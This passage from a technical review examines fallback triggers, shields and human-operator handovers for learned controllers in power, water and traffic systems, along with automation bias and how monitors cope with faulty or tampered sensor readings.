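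The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned controller. If the offline optimiser knew the day's demand and prices in advance, as the word "offline" suggests, no live controller could match it. A learned controller responds much faster than a solver, but speed matters little on this feeder, where decisions are an hour apart and the fallback solves an optimisation problem in time. The utility also still has to pay to maintain a network model, because the fallback depends on one.

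The better argument for the learned controller is that its training rewards results over the whole day, while the fallback minimises only the current hour's cost. Charging a battery at night costs money now and pays off the next day, so the fallback's objective doesn't favour it. In the 20-kilovolt network, daytime electricity costs 56% more than off-peak, so on ordinary days the learned controller could well be cheaper to run than the fallback.

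On the critical states, the fallback did better than the learned controller on both measures, recovering 90.7% of the lost reward at the 10% tolerance. The risk of a high constraint cost kept falling as Zhang increased the share of days under fallback, so on safety alone it would be best to use the fallback all the time. The case for the learned controller depends on how much it saves on the remaining days. A run of ordinary days using only the fallback would settle this, but Zhang does not report that comparison.

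### A shield for line switching

In Malik's controller for transmission grids, a high-level policy chooses among abstract actions, and a one-step shield checks each choice. The controller has no uncertainty score. According to the appendix, the policy can disconnect one line or do nothing, and if an action would load a line above 98% of its limit, the shield replaces it with "do nothing". The main text instead describes a search for a corrective action.

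Malik trained the policy on a 14-bus grid, then tested it on that grid and, without retraining, on larger ones. An episode ends after 200 steps, or earlier if the grid collapses. A peak loading of 1.00 in the table is the thermal limit.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line outage | One policy, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
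| Small grid, line outage | One policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line outage | Two layers with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | One policy, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two layers, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two layers with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Adding a shield to the single policy tripled its survival time after a line outage. However, the average peak loading was 14% over the limit, although Malik presents the limit as a hard rule that the shield enforces at every step. The likely reason is that the outage itself overloads a line. If no available action removes the overload, the shield can only choose among unsafe options. It can block a bad action, but it cannot increase a generator's output or switch to a verified policy.

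The full design survived every outage episode, with one shield veto in four episodes. Such rare intervention can hardly explain the survival, so most of the improvement must come from the two-layer policy. Malik gives no outage result for that policy without its shield, so this inference is unconfirmed.

On the large grid, the results do not support Malik's conclusion that a single policy is insufficient for safety-critical control. The single policy survived all 200 steps without a shield, and its peak loading was only one percentage point higher than the full design's. The shield did lower the two-layer policy's peak loading, from 0.98 to 0.87.

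Malik's figures need independent confirmation. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing the charts. It describes the large grid as having 118 buses in one passage and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. It also does not explain how a network with one output for each line of a small grid can choose among the lines of a larger one.

### Reverting to standard frequency control

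*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) applies a simulation check to a much faster problem. Grid frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and standard automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds to restore it. Grids with many wind and solar plants have less inertia, the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency, so there is less time to react.

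The learned controller is a decision transformer, a type of network also used in language models. It takes the last 3.2 seconds of grid states and control actions, plus a target score, and outputs a change in the setting of each of 48 generators. Shamseldein trained it on 12 simulated hours of operation by a conventional PID controller with added noise. The test grid is a 140-bus model of north-eastern North America in which wind turbines replace the 14 largest generators.

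Every proposal has to pass two checks. The first uses a linear approximation to predict the flow on each of the 233 lines. It also limits changes in output, but only to 300 MW in a tenth of a second, which is far faster than conventional power stations can change their output. The second check treats the whole grid as one rotating machine and simulates its frequency for the next second. It rejects a proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz, where customers start being disconnected automatically, or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If a proposal fails either check, the standard PID controller sets the generators instead. Generating and checking a proposal takes about 10 milliseconds.

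Shamseldein's main claim is that the learned controller reduces area control error, which combines deviations in frequency and in the power exchanged with neighbouring areas, by more than 99%. But the standard controller accumulated only 0.26 megawatt-seconds of error over a 40-second episode, an average of about 6.5 kilowatts. There was almost nothing to correct because the simulator forces generation and demand to balance at every step. The lowest frequency was 59.407 Hz with both controllers, and the learned controller's dispatch cost was about 2% higher, a difference well within the variation between episodes. After a reviewer objected, Shamseldein concedes that the 99% figure could mislead on its own.

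The fallback ran in 0.78% of steps in the main test. In a separate test, how often it ran depended heavily on inertia. The inertia constant in the table is in seconds, and a lower value means frequency changes faster.

| Inertia constant | Share of fallback |
|---|---|
| 5.2 s (original grid) | 99.9% |
| 4.1 s | 99.9% |
| 3.1 s (main test condition) | 1.6% |
| 2.1 s | 11.5% |

On the original grid, where frequency changes more slowly and control should be easier, the learned controller almost never ran. Shamseldein attributes this to training on a grid with lower inertia. But the training data varied inertia between 3 and 8 seconds. That range includes both cases with 99.9% fallback and excludes the last case, which needed far less fallback, so something else probably went wrong. In service, the standard controller would have kept the frequency steady, so an operator who monitored only the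 frequency would not have noticed that the learned controller was idle.

The low figure in the main test also depends on which trained network Shamseldein used. Another network, trained on the same full dataset, needed the fallback 14.0% of the time, and one trained on half the data needed it 16.4% of the time. A version trained for a test of different time steps needed it at least 95% of the time. A utility should therefore measure the fallback rate each time it retrains the network.

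The checks also cannot account for generators in different regions swinging against each other, because they use a model with a single rotating machine. The evidence on how well the learned controller damps these swings is mixed. In a linear analysis of the low-inertia grid, the standard controller more than doubled the damping of the main swing, from 0.0140 to 0.0315, while the learned controller left it at 0.0140. Shamseldein argues, fairly, that a linear analysis cannot capture what the learned controller does. In simulated runs, frequency oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz had less than a thousandth as much energy under the learned controller as under the standard one, and a plot shows faster settling after the loss of a line between two regions. But the damping measured in the main test was lower with the learned controller (0.0019 against 0.0051), and Shamseldein concedes that the forced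 balance of generation and demand prevents a meaningful comparison of settling or damping in these runs.

Sudden line failures are otherwise almost untested. Shamseldein simulated 20, and in 19 the power-flow calculation found no solution. Shamseldein attributes this to the solver and the test grid, but the voltage could also have collapsed in some of those cases, and the results are not enough to tell which explanation is right. All 20 generator failures gave usable results, and the fallback ran about 1% of the time.

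### Uncertainty scores and simulation checks compared

The fallback rates in these papers do not show which approach is better. Zhang counts days on which the fallback ran, while Shamseldein counts tenth-of-a-second intervals. They also used different grids and disturbances. The papers do show what each kind of trigger needs and where it is likely to fail.

| | Uncertainty score | Simulation check |
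|---|---|---|
| Measures | Disagreement about future costs and violations | Line flows or frequency just after the action |
| Needs | Examples of states that went badly | A current model of the grid |
| Looks ahead | Over the rest of the day | One step, or one second |
| Misses | Errors that all critics share | Slow harm, and effects missing from the model |

The time horizon matters because discharging a battery now can lead to an overload hours later. In Zhang's 20-kilovolt network, each battery holds 2 MWh and can deliver 0.5 MW. If a controller discharges a full battery at that rate from 2 p.m., the battery is empty by 6 p.m., just before the evening peak. Each hourly action can pass a one-step check because no line is overloaded until the battery is empty. The critics' predictions include the evening, so their disagreement could rise before the battery runs out. It would not rise if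 they had all learned the same wrong forecast, but a simulation check would still block the first action that overloaded a line.

The two triggers can work together, with the simulation check blocking single actions and the uncertainty score limiting slow commitments such as battery use. Before entering service, Zhang's and Shamseldein's rules would also need hysteresis or a minimum dwell time for the fallback, because both are re-evaluated from scratch at every step.

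A more basic limit of all three tests is that the model that checks the actions or computes the fallback closely matches the simulated grid, with the correct line ratings and switch positions. On a real network, a crew may have moved a switch without updating the records. The shield would then approve actions based on the old switch position, and Zhang's optimal power flow would calculate settings from it. Malik acknowledges that a real shield would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator, and Shamseldein leaves delayed and noisy readings to later work.

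None of the three papers reports a test on hardware or a live grid, but simulation could expose some of these problems before such tests. Researchers could change a switch position or a line rating in the simulated grid, leave the old value in the checking model, and count the dangerous actions that pass. They could also run both kinds of trigger on the same days and compare how much each reduces harm per hour of fallback. Staff behaviour is harder to simulate. In the papers' tests, nobody had to notice that the fallback was running, work out why, or decide whether to give control back to the learned controller.

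## Handing decisions to human operators

Depending on the control system, an operator approves every action, supervises the learned controller and can veto its actions, or takes over when the software prompts them to. These arrangements require different amounts of the operator's time and attention.

### Approval, veto and takeover

The time operators spend approving actions grows in proportion to the number of actions. Google's cooling controller acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator spent two minutes checking each action, approvals would take 9.6 hours a day. Approval therefore suits rare decisions with large consequences, such as reconnecting a district after an outage.

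A veto takes less time but more vigilance, because the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. If the software waits 30 seconds before each action and the operator glances at the screen once every five minutes, the operator will see only about one action in ten before it happens.

Takeover on request leaves the operator free for other work, but the operator's response time counts as delay. In the one-variable example, no trigger was safe with a delay of 14 steps. If each step lasts ten seconds, a person who needs two and a half minutes to understand the situation is too slow to be the fallback. An automatic policy has to stabilise the plant first, and then the operator can decide what to do.

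Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight. The last column of the table adds what each would demand of staff.

| Mode | The person's part | Suggested use | Demand on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine operation | Balancing loads within milliseconds | Testing the safeguards in advance |
| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance, steady operation | Long watchfulness, rare action |
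| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system acts | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network | Minutes for each decision |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and escalation rules | Crises and disaster recovery | Preparation, and authority to change priorities |

They also match the modes to sectors. In energy and transport, they recommend supervision or approval for normal work and human command in large emergencies. They make approval the default in hospitals. For spacecraft and other remote machines, they recommend automatic or supervised operation, partly because signals take too long to arrive. The mapping is based on argument rather than tests. It covers robots and vehicles, such as drones that inspect pylons, so it is less useful for a load forecaster, which does not move anything itself.

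Sharma and Pursiainen expect a system to change modes as conditions change, and they acknowledge that stress and information overload make human judgement worse in a crisis. Changing modes is sensible, but it gives operators more to decide at such times, so the system's requests for help have to be easy to understand.

### What a handover message should contain

An operator who receives a message such as "Model confidence 41%. Take control?" still has to find out what is wrong and how urgent it is. A useful message covers six things, shown here for a hypothetical water tank with a surface area of 100 square metres.

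| Part | Text on the operator's screen at 02:00 |
|---|---|
| What changed | Tank level fell 30 cm in the last hour, although metered inflow equalled metered outflow |
| What the model proposed | Keep the pump at 40 cubic metres an hour |
| Why it is unsure | 30 cubic metres are missing. Possible leak or faulty level sensor. No similar case in the training data |
| What the fallback is doing | Level controller in charge since 01:58, pump at its maximum of 50 cubic metres an hour |
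| How long the operator has | Level reaches its lower limit at about 07:00. Decide by 05:00 |
| What happens if nobody answers | 02:15: the system calls the duty engineer. 05:00: it lowers the supply pressure |

The operator's deadline must account for the morning rise in water use. The water is 1.2 m above the tank's lower limit. Customers use 40 cubic metres an hour and another 30 may be leaking, so the level drops 20 cm an hour even with the pump at its maximum. At 06:00, use rises to 60 cubic metres an hour, which doubles the rate of fall, so the water would reach the limit at 07:00 rather than 08:00. A repair crew needs 90 minutes to close off the pipe. With a 30-minute margin for error, the operator has until 05:00. The software should take the morning rise from a fixed schedule, since it has just withdrawn control from the learned model.

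The default action also has to give an operator who responds late more time to act. If lower pressure cuts use and leakage by 20 cubic metres an hour from 05:00, the tank lasts until about 09:00. That is two hours longer, although some customers get a weaker supply.

The operator first has to find out which explanation is right. If the level sensor is faulty and nothing is leaking, the fallback is overfilling the tank by 10 cm an hour. A pressure gauge at the tank outlet would show which one is right, so the message should also include the gauge's reading or where to find it.

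### Alarm limits and queues

Process plants have long had to limit how often they interrupt operators. Under the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191, an alarm should signal something that needs a timely response from the operator. Engineers review every alarm, remove those that call for no action, and prioritize the rest. By the usual benchmarks, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is probably acceptable for one operator, and two is about the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as an alarm flood.

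These limits are on the number of alarms, but a handover can take much longer to handle than an ordinary alarm. Ten handovers an hour are within the upper limit of twelve, yet at four minutes each they fill 40 minutes of the hour. The table shows how long a new handover would wait if handovers arrived independently at random and each took exactly four minutes.

| Handovers an hour | Share of time occupied | Average wait before the operator starts |
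|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 1.3 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes |

Handovers from learned controllers are unlikely to be independent, because one storm can make many controllers uncertain at the same time. If fifty handovers arrive at once and each takes four minutes, one operator needs 200 minutes to clear them, and the average handover waits 98 minutes before the operator starts on it. If the usual ten an hour keep arriving as well, the operator has only 20 minutes of each hour for the backlog and needs ten hours to clear it. With a deadline of ten minutes, one operator could finish two of the fifty in time, and finishing all fifty would take 25 operators.

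Utilities will not keep 25 operators on standby for a storm, so the system has to be designed to prevent a queue of requests. The software can group requests with a common cause into one message, such as "50 pumping stations on fallback, cause: unfamiliar weather". It can also sort the remaining requests by deadline and ensure that each has a default action that stays safe for longer than the expected wait. Reducing false alarms also helps, because they add to the same queue.

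### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 seems to have produced such a queue. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and describes videos of driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), largely confirms the mechanism. The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests came close together that a backlog formed, and in some cases the slow responses added to congestion. Waymo then paused service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to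 depots in waves.

Waymo says that it introduced the checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Such a rule can work well until one event triggers many requests at once and they form a queue. Waiting for an answer was also a poor fallback, because a car that stops in a junction blocks other traffic. Commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis blocked one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult when remote staff handle each car separately.

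The account leaves out the numbers of requests and staff and the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell whether more staff would have been enough. Waymo chose to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes some human checks in the conditions that once seemed to need them. Whether that is safer depends on how often the checks had changed a car's decision, which Waymo does not report either.

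### Warnings under an attention budget

Grid researchers have tried to make a controller limit how often it asks human operators for help. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition in which software agents ran a simulated grid and had to warn an operator before they failed. The grid was a third of a standard 118-bus test network, and an automatic opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The final test had 24 scenarios, each covering one week in five-minute steps. A scenario ended early if any customers lost power.

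The operator's attention was represented as a budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent could therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait about 16 hours to send another. The agent also had to name one of three areas of the grid in each alarm.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Any later, and the operator would have no time to study the problem. Any earlier, and the warning would be too vague. The best lead time was 35 minutes. An agent scored 100 for a week without failure and −200 for a failure without a valid alarm. For a failure with one, the score was

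*100 × (1 − |35 − lead time|/25) × F*

where *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if not. The published scores fit a more forgiving version, in which the fraction is squared. For example, an alarm 45 minutes ahead in the wrong area earned 56 points, whereas the printed formula gives 40. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid 70%.

| | xd_silly (winner) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
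|---|---|---|
| Weeks without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms a day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |

The winner simulated its best sequences of actions up to four steps ahead and sent an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and used up its alarm budget more often. In one January week, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count.

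Even the winner would often have interrupted the operator unnecessarily. Its alarm rate implies roughly 80 alarms over the test, but it gave timely warning of only five failures. In the other cases, the agent usually handled the problem without help. The scores also imply that only one of the nine valid alarms in the table named the right area, while guessing among the three areas would get three right on average.

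Marot and colleagues then tried a simple alarm rule on two agents of their own. The rule sent an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios with an agent that took no action, but in only 10 with an agent that corrected problems, because it wasted alarms on overloads that the agent was about to fix. Simulating further line failures in advance raised the figures to 21 and 13. A more capable controller is therefore harder to supervise with simple rules, since the failures that remain are the complicated ones.

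No operators took part in the competition, and raising an alarm did not trigger any help. The results show how well software can time a warning, but not whether a person with 35 minutes' notice could have kept the grid running.

### What AI4REALNET has tested with operators

Slides from AI4REALNET (2026), an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, list the same kind of alarm function in its open-source assistant. The project has also tested a different tool, GridOptions, with real operators, who make every decision themselves. GridOptions suggests several ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, with the evidence for and against each. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues expect this approach to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI.

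In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested a tool in the control room of the Dutch grid operator TenneT with the tool's eight users, all senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks. Four made no mistakes and needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two asked for help more often. The average scores were 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust in AI.

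Three of the operators also rated usability at 92 and workload at 0 out of 100. The workload score is weak evidence of what the workload would be during a storm, because the sessions were calm and two of the three operators had been among the best at the tasks. More importantly, Viebahn and colleagues did not include cases in which the tool gave poor advice, so their results show that experienced staff can use the tool but not whether they would notice when it was wrong.

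AI4REALNET has prepared broader tests. By September 2025, it had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with procedures for measuring workload and trust, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's research-results service. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns. As of May 2026, the GridOptions study is the only publication on the project's CORDIS list whose title clearly indicates a test with operators.

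### Over-reliance on wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Omission errors matter for monitors because staff may take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

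Some of the clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
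|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. A control room differs in many ways, and a load forecaster in use would not be badly wrong 30% of the time. Still, ten correct suggestions were enough to produce this effect, and an operator may have seen years of good forecasts before the first bad one.

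*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports much smaller losses in an experiment on reading X-rays. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. The losses may have been smaller because participants recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Operators could do the same when there is time, for example by writing down their own estimate of the morning peak before opening the forecast.

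Based on the students' figures, AI feedback raises average accuracy as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 57% of cases. That is reassuring under normal conditions, but distribution shift can make the advice wrong far more often than usual, and the habit of following it then does harm.

One remedy is to show operators how uncertain the model is. Marot and colleagues distinguish a passive form, which displays a confidence level beside every proposal, from an active form, which warns operators only when confidence is low. The passive form gives operators a number to read hundreds of times a day, and they could easily start ignoring it. The active form requires less attention but can lead to omission errors when the monitor misses something. The X-ray experiment used heatmaps and yes-or-no decisions, so it does not show whether a stated probability would have made people more careful.

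Decision support can also help. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared 47 people working with or without AI advice in a simulated chemical control room. Those with the advice reported less workload and had better awareness of the situation. Abbas and colleagues also cite a nuclear-plant experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. These results are consistent with the mammogram experiment, because advice that usually helps people can still mislead them when it is wrong.

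### Taking over after hours of watching

An operator who has watched a controller run smoothly for hours may know little about the current state of the plant. Marot and colleagues call this the out-of-the-loop effect. An operator who has to step in suddenly must first work out what the problem is and where, so the handover takes longer than the assumed four minutes.

Control-room experiments can miss this effect because their sessions are short. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. They split them into four groups of 23. The first had basic controls, the second also had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third had both of these plus on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus AI support. In two of the three scenarios, an automatic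 controller failed and participants had to switch to manual control. In the hardest scenario, they faced a flood of alarms and had to keep the reactor running for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field was expected to need to repair the cooling.

The design allows a fair comparison of the four kinds of support, but the faults began only 60 seconds into each session, when participants were alert and expecting something to happen. An operator at 4 a.m. on a quiet night may react more slowly, so a utility that bases its deadlines on such experiments should allow extra time.

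Amazu and colleagues also searched ordinary plant logs for signs that an operator will not cope, using measures such as reaction times, silenced alarms and the number of displays opened. They report that some of these measures helped predict success or failure. A monitor could use them to call a second person early, without requiring staff to wear eye trackers.

Manual skill may fade as well if the controller does all the routine work. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes this risk for surgeons, and the same reasoning applies to operators, though how fast their skills fade is uncertain. Running the plant by hand on the days set aside for testing the fallback would give them some practice, but with one such day a month, three shifts a day and five crews in rotation, each crew would get a manual shift only about once every seven weeks. Operators would still have to practice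 handling storms and equipment failures on a simulator.

### Learning to defer

In all of these arrangements, the software asks for help when the model is unsure. Learning to defer also takes into account how well the person is likely to do. Engineers collect past cases with the model's answer, the operator's answer and the true outcome. From these, they train the software to estimate the probability *p_M(x)* that the model is right about case *x*, and the probability *p_H(x)* that the operator is. If all mistakes cost the same, the case goes to the operator when

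*p_H(x) > p_M(x)*

*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) contrasts this with rejection learning, which is based only on the model's confidence. For example, rejection learning might hand over every case in which the model's probability of being right is below 0.80.

| Case | Model right | Operator right | Rejection learning | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
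| Noisy sensor on a remote line | 0.70 | 0.60 | Operator | Model |
| Familiar fault near a site that staff know well | 0.90 | 0.97 | Model | Operator |

Rejection learning assigns both cases to the worse decision-maker. It gives the operator the case that is hard for the model but even harder for people, and leaves the model the case that the operator would handle better.

The rule changes when the operator's time is limited. If fifty cases arrive at once and the operator has 20 minutes, they can take only five. If all mistakes are equally serious, the operator should get the five cases with the largest gain, *p_H − p_M*, even if they would do better than the AI on thirty. Pearson uses an optimisation program to assign cases within such limits, and allows for some mistakes being more serious than others.

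The method is hard to apply to infrastructure because it needs many past cases with human decisions, and dangerous states are rare. It also fails under distribution shift. Both probabilities come from past data, so on a morning at −20 °C the software may overestimate the model's accuracy and misjudge the operator's. One of Pearson's remedies first checks whether each case is familiar and sends unfamiliar ones straight to a person. This did better than existing methods when conditions changed, but the tests used bank-fraud data and simulated experts. In a storm, nearly every case could be unfamiliar, and the remedy would send them all to the same control room at once. The operator's accuracy would then probably be lower than any recorded on calm days.

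### Safeguard or scapegoat

Operators sometimes prevent failures that software would have caused, as the Hydro-Québec operator did in the heatwave of May 2024. Critics argue that a human in the loop mainly gives an organisation someone to blame. Sharma and Pursiainen partly accept this criticism, noting that delegating decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself.

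Whether an operator should be held responsible for a decision depends on whether they could have changed the outcome. The operator of the leaking tank had three hours, a probable cause and a gauge to check, so it is fair to hold that person responsible. An operator with 50 requests and a ten-minute deadline could have reviewed only two, and approving the other 48 unread would not improve safety.

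Even when operators have enough time to review a proposal, their approval is a weak safeguard if they trust the system too much. Suppose a controller makes ten unsafe proposals a year and operator approval is the only safeguard. If operators recognised bad proposals as often as the most experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly when given wrong advice, five or six would still get through. At the least experienced radiologists' rate, eight would. Human approval therefore works better alongside an automatic monitor and fallback than in place of them.

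A utility can measure how much protection its operators provide by mixing wrong AI proposals with correct ones in simulator exercises and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject, both on a quiet shift and during an alarm flood. In live operation, the software can record what each handover message contained, how many other requests were waiting and how much time the operator had left. If an operator approves a harmful action with 30 seconds left and 20 requests waiting, reviewers can use the record to trace the mistake to the people who set the staffing and deadlines.

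## Faulty and manipulated measurements

An operator who takes over from a learned controller usually looks at the same readings the controller used. Suppose the level sensor in a water tank freezes at 3.2 m while the water keeps rising by 20 cm an hour towards the overflow at 4.0 m. The controller keeps the pump running because the tank seems to have room. The networks in the ensemble agree because levels near 3.2 m are common in their training data. The monitor raises no alarm because the reading is below its 3.6 m trigger, and the operator's screen also shows 3.2 m. The tank overflows four hours after the sensor freezes.

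### A stuck gauge at Buncefield

A stuck gauge helped cause the largest fire in peacetime Britain, at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005. *Buncefield*, by the regulators' Competent Authority, describes conventional controls that failed in the same way as those on the tank above. Petrol was flowing into a storage tank when the level display stopped rising at 3:05 a.m. Control-room staff relied on level alarms to control the filling, but all three alarms used the stuck gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the valves at a very high level, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. Petrol was spilling by 5:37, and the vapour exploded soon after 6 a.m., injuring more than 40 people.

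Comparing the displayed level with the inflow would have exposed the fault early. Petrol arrived at about 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, so within ten minutes the display would have been short by more than 90 cubic metres. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm for such a mismatch, but the site had not upgraded. Its supervisors also had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline.

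The failures of the gauge and the switch were partly linked. The same contractor had installed the switch without fully understanding it and maintained the gauge without finding out why it kept sticking. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components, though Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that no definition is generally accepted. The nuclear industry's definition requires the faults to exist at the same time or within a short interval.

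### What authentication can and cannot do

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, and authentication confirms which device sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. Neither shows that the content is true. A stuck gauge can send a correctly signed message that contains the wrong level. Al-Eryani makes the same point about mobile networks, whose controllers use data derived from customers' phones. A phone can pass every cryptographic check while its owner influences the conditions it reports.

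Access controls are still worth having, because many devices lack even a password. Hindustan Times' *Is Iran hacking US fuel systems?* relays a CNN report that hackers accessed fuel-tank gauges at petrol stations in several US states and changed some of the displayed readings, but not the amount of fuel in the tanks. A US government alert, summarised in the National Law Review's *CISA + Partner Warn That Automatic Tank Gauge Systems Are Being Targeted* (2026), warns that intruders could also disable the gauges' alerts. The agencies advise using strong passwords and taking the gauges off the internet, which would prevent many such intrusions but not faults such as a stuck gauge.

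### Two sensors or three

Suppose the tank has two level sensors, one reading 3.2 m and the other 3.9 m. If either could be wrong, software cannot tell from these two numbers alone which is right. If a third sensor reads 3.2 m and at most one of the three is wrong, the 3.9 m reading must be the wrong one. If two could be wrong, the tank needs five sensors. More generally, *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) shows that software cannot reliably reconstruct a system's state when half or more of its sensors are corrupted.

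The third sensor can measure flow instead of level. If both level sensors read 3.0 m at midnight and the flow meters have since recorded a net inflow of 20 cubic metres into a tank of 100 square metres, the level should now be 3.2 m. This estimate gets worse with time. An inflow meter that reads 2% high at 60 cubic metres an hour adds 1.2 cm an hour to the estimated level, or 29 cm in a day, so engineers have to reset the calculation regularly to a level they have confirmed.

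Voting protects much less against failures that share a cause. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of being wrong at any moment. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more are wrong is about 0.03%. Engineers often model shared causes with a beta factor, the fraction of failures that affect all the sensors together. The trade site Instrumentation Tools gives 1% to 5% as a common assumption for well-designed systems. At 5%, the chance of a wrong majority rises to about 0.08%. Adding two more sensors of the same type reduces it only to 0.05%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A different type of sensor, with its own power supply and connection to the tank, would probably help more.

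### The condition for a reliable monitor

In a September 2026 preprint, Al-Eryani, of the company NeuroBazar, extends the voting argument to runtime assurance. Up to *q* channels (streams of readings) may be false. Without measurement noise, the monitor keeps its safety guarantee if and only if it could still recover the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2*q* channels.

The factor of two arises because two different plant states can both fit the readings, each on the assumption that a different group of up to *q* channels is false. The channels outside these two groups, which contain at most 2*q* channels in total, fit both states. If those remaining channels are enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity, it has the same value in both states, so the monitor does not need to identify which state is real.

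In the linear version, the state *x* and the readings *y* follow

*xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ* and *yₖ = Cxₖ + aₖ*

where *u* is the control action and *aₖ* is the error in the readings, which is nonzero on at most *q* channels. The safety-relevant quantity is *Hx*. The condition is that, whichever 2*q* channels the engineer removes, any difference *z* between two states that never shows up in the remaining readings satisfies *Hz = 0*.

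A summary of a system's state can be easier to protect from false measurements than the full state. Suppose two connected water tanks each have a level sensor, two separate sets of flow meters each give the total volume, and one of these four channels may be false. The two levels also add up to a total, so the monitor has three values for it. At least two of them are right, so the monitor can recover the total by taking the value on which two agree. But if the levels disagree with both flow-meter totals, one level sensor is wrong and the monitor cannot tell which, so it cannot determine how the water is split between the tanks.

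The corresponding condition for recovering the whole state is older. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) cites proofs of it for linear systems, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends it to a class of nonlinear systems. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) had also used a condition equivalent to Al-Eryani's in a proof that a safe control action exists. This earlier work makes the central idea more credible than it would be if it rested on a single new preprint.

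Al-Eryani's result applies only to monitors that keep the learned controller in charge until the plant leaves the trigger set. A monitor that switches to the fallback whenever there is doubt can be safe without the condition, but it uses the fallback more often. The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that the learned controller can drive the plant into the state that the readings fail to show, which it could not do in a six-cell network with only one or two controllable cells.

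### Figures for a mobile network

Al-Eryani tested the condition on a model of six mobile-network cells arranged in a ring. Six channels came from phone reports and two from counters inside the base stations. The number of false channels the monitor could tolerate depended on what it had to recover.

| Safety-relevant quantity | Tolerable false channels |
|---|---|
| Load in all six cells | 1 |
| Load in one cell, or in two opposite cells | 2 |
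| Load in three neighbouring or three alternating cells | 1 |
| Total load | 3 |

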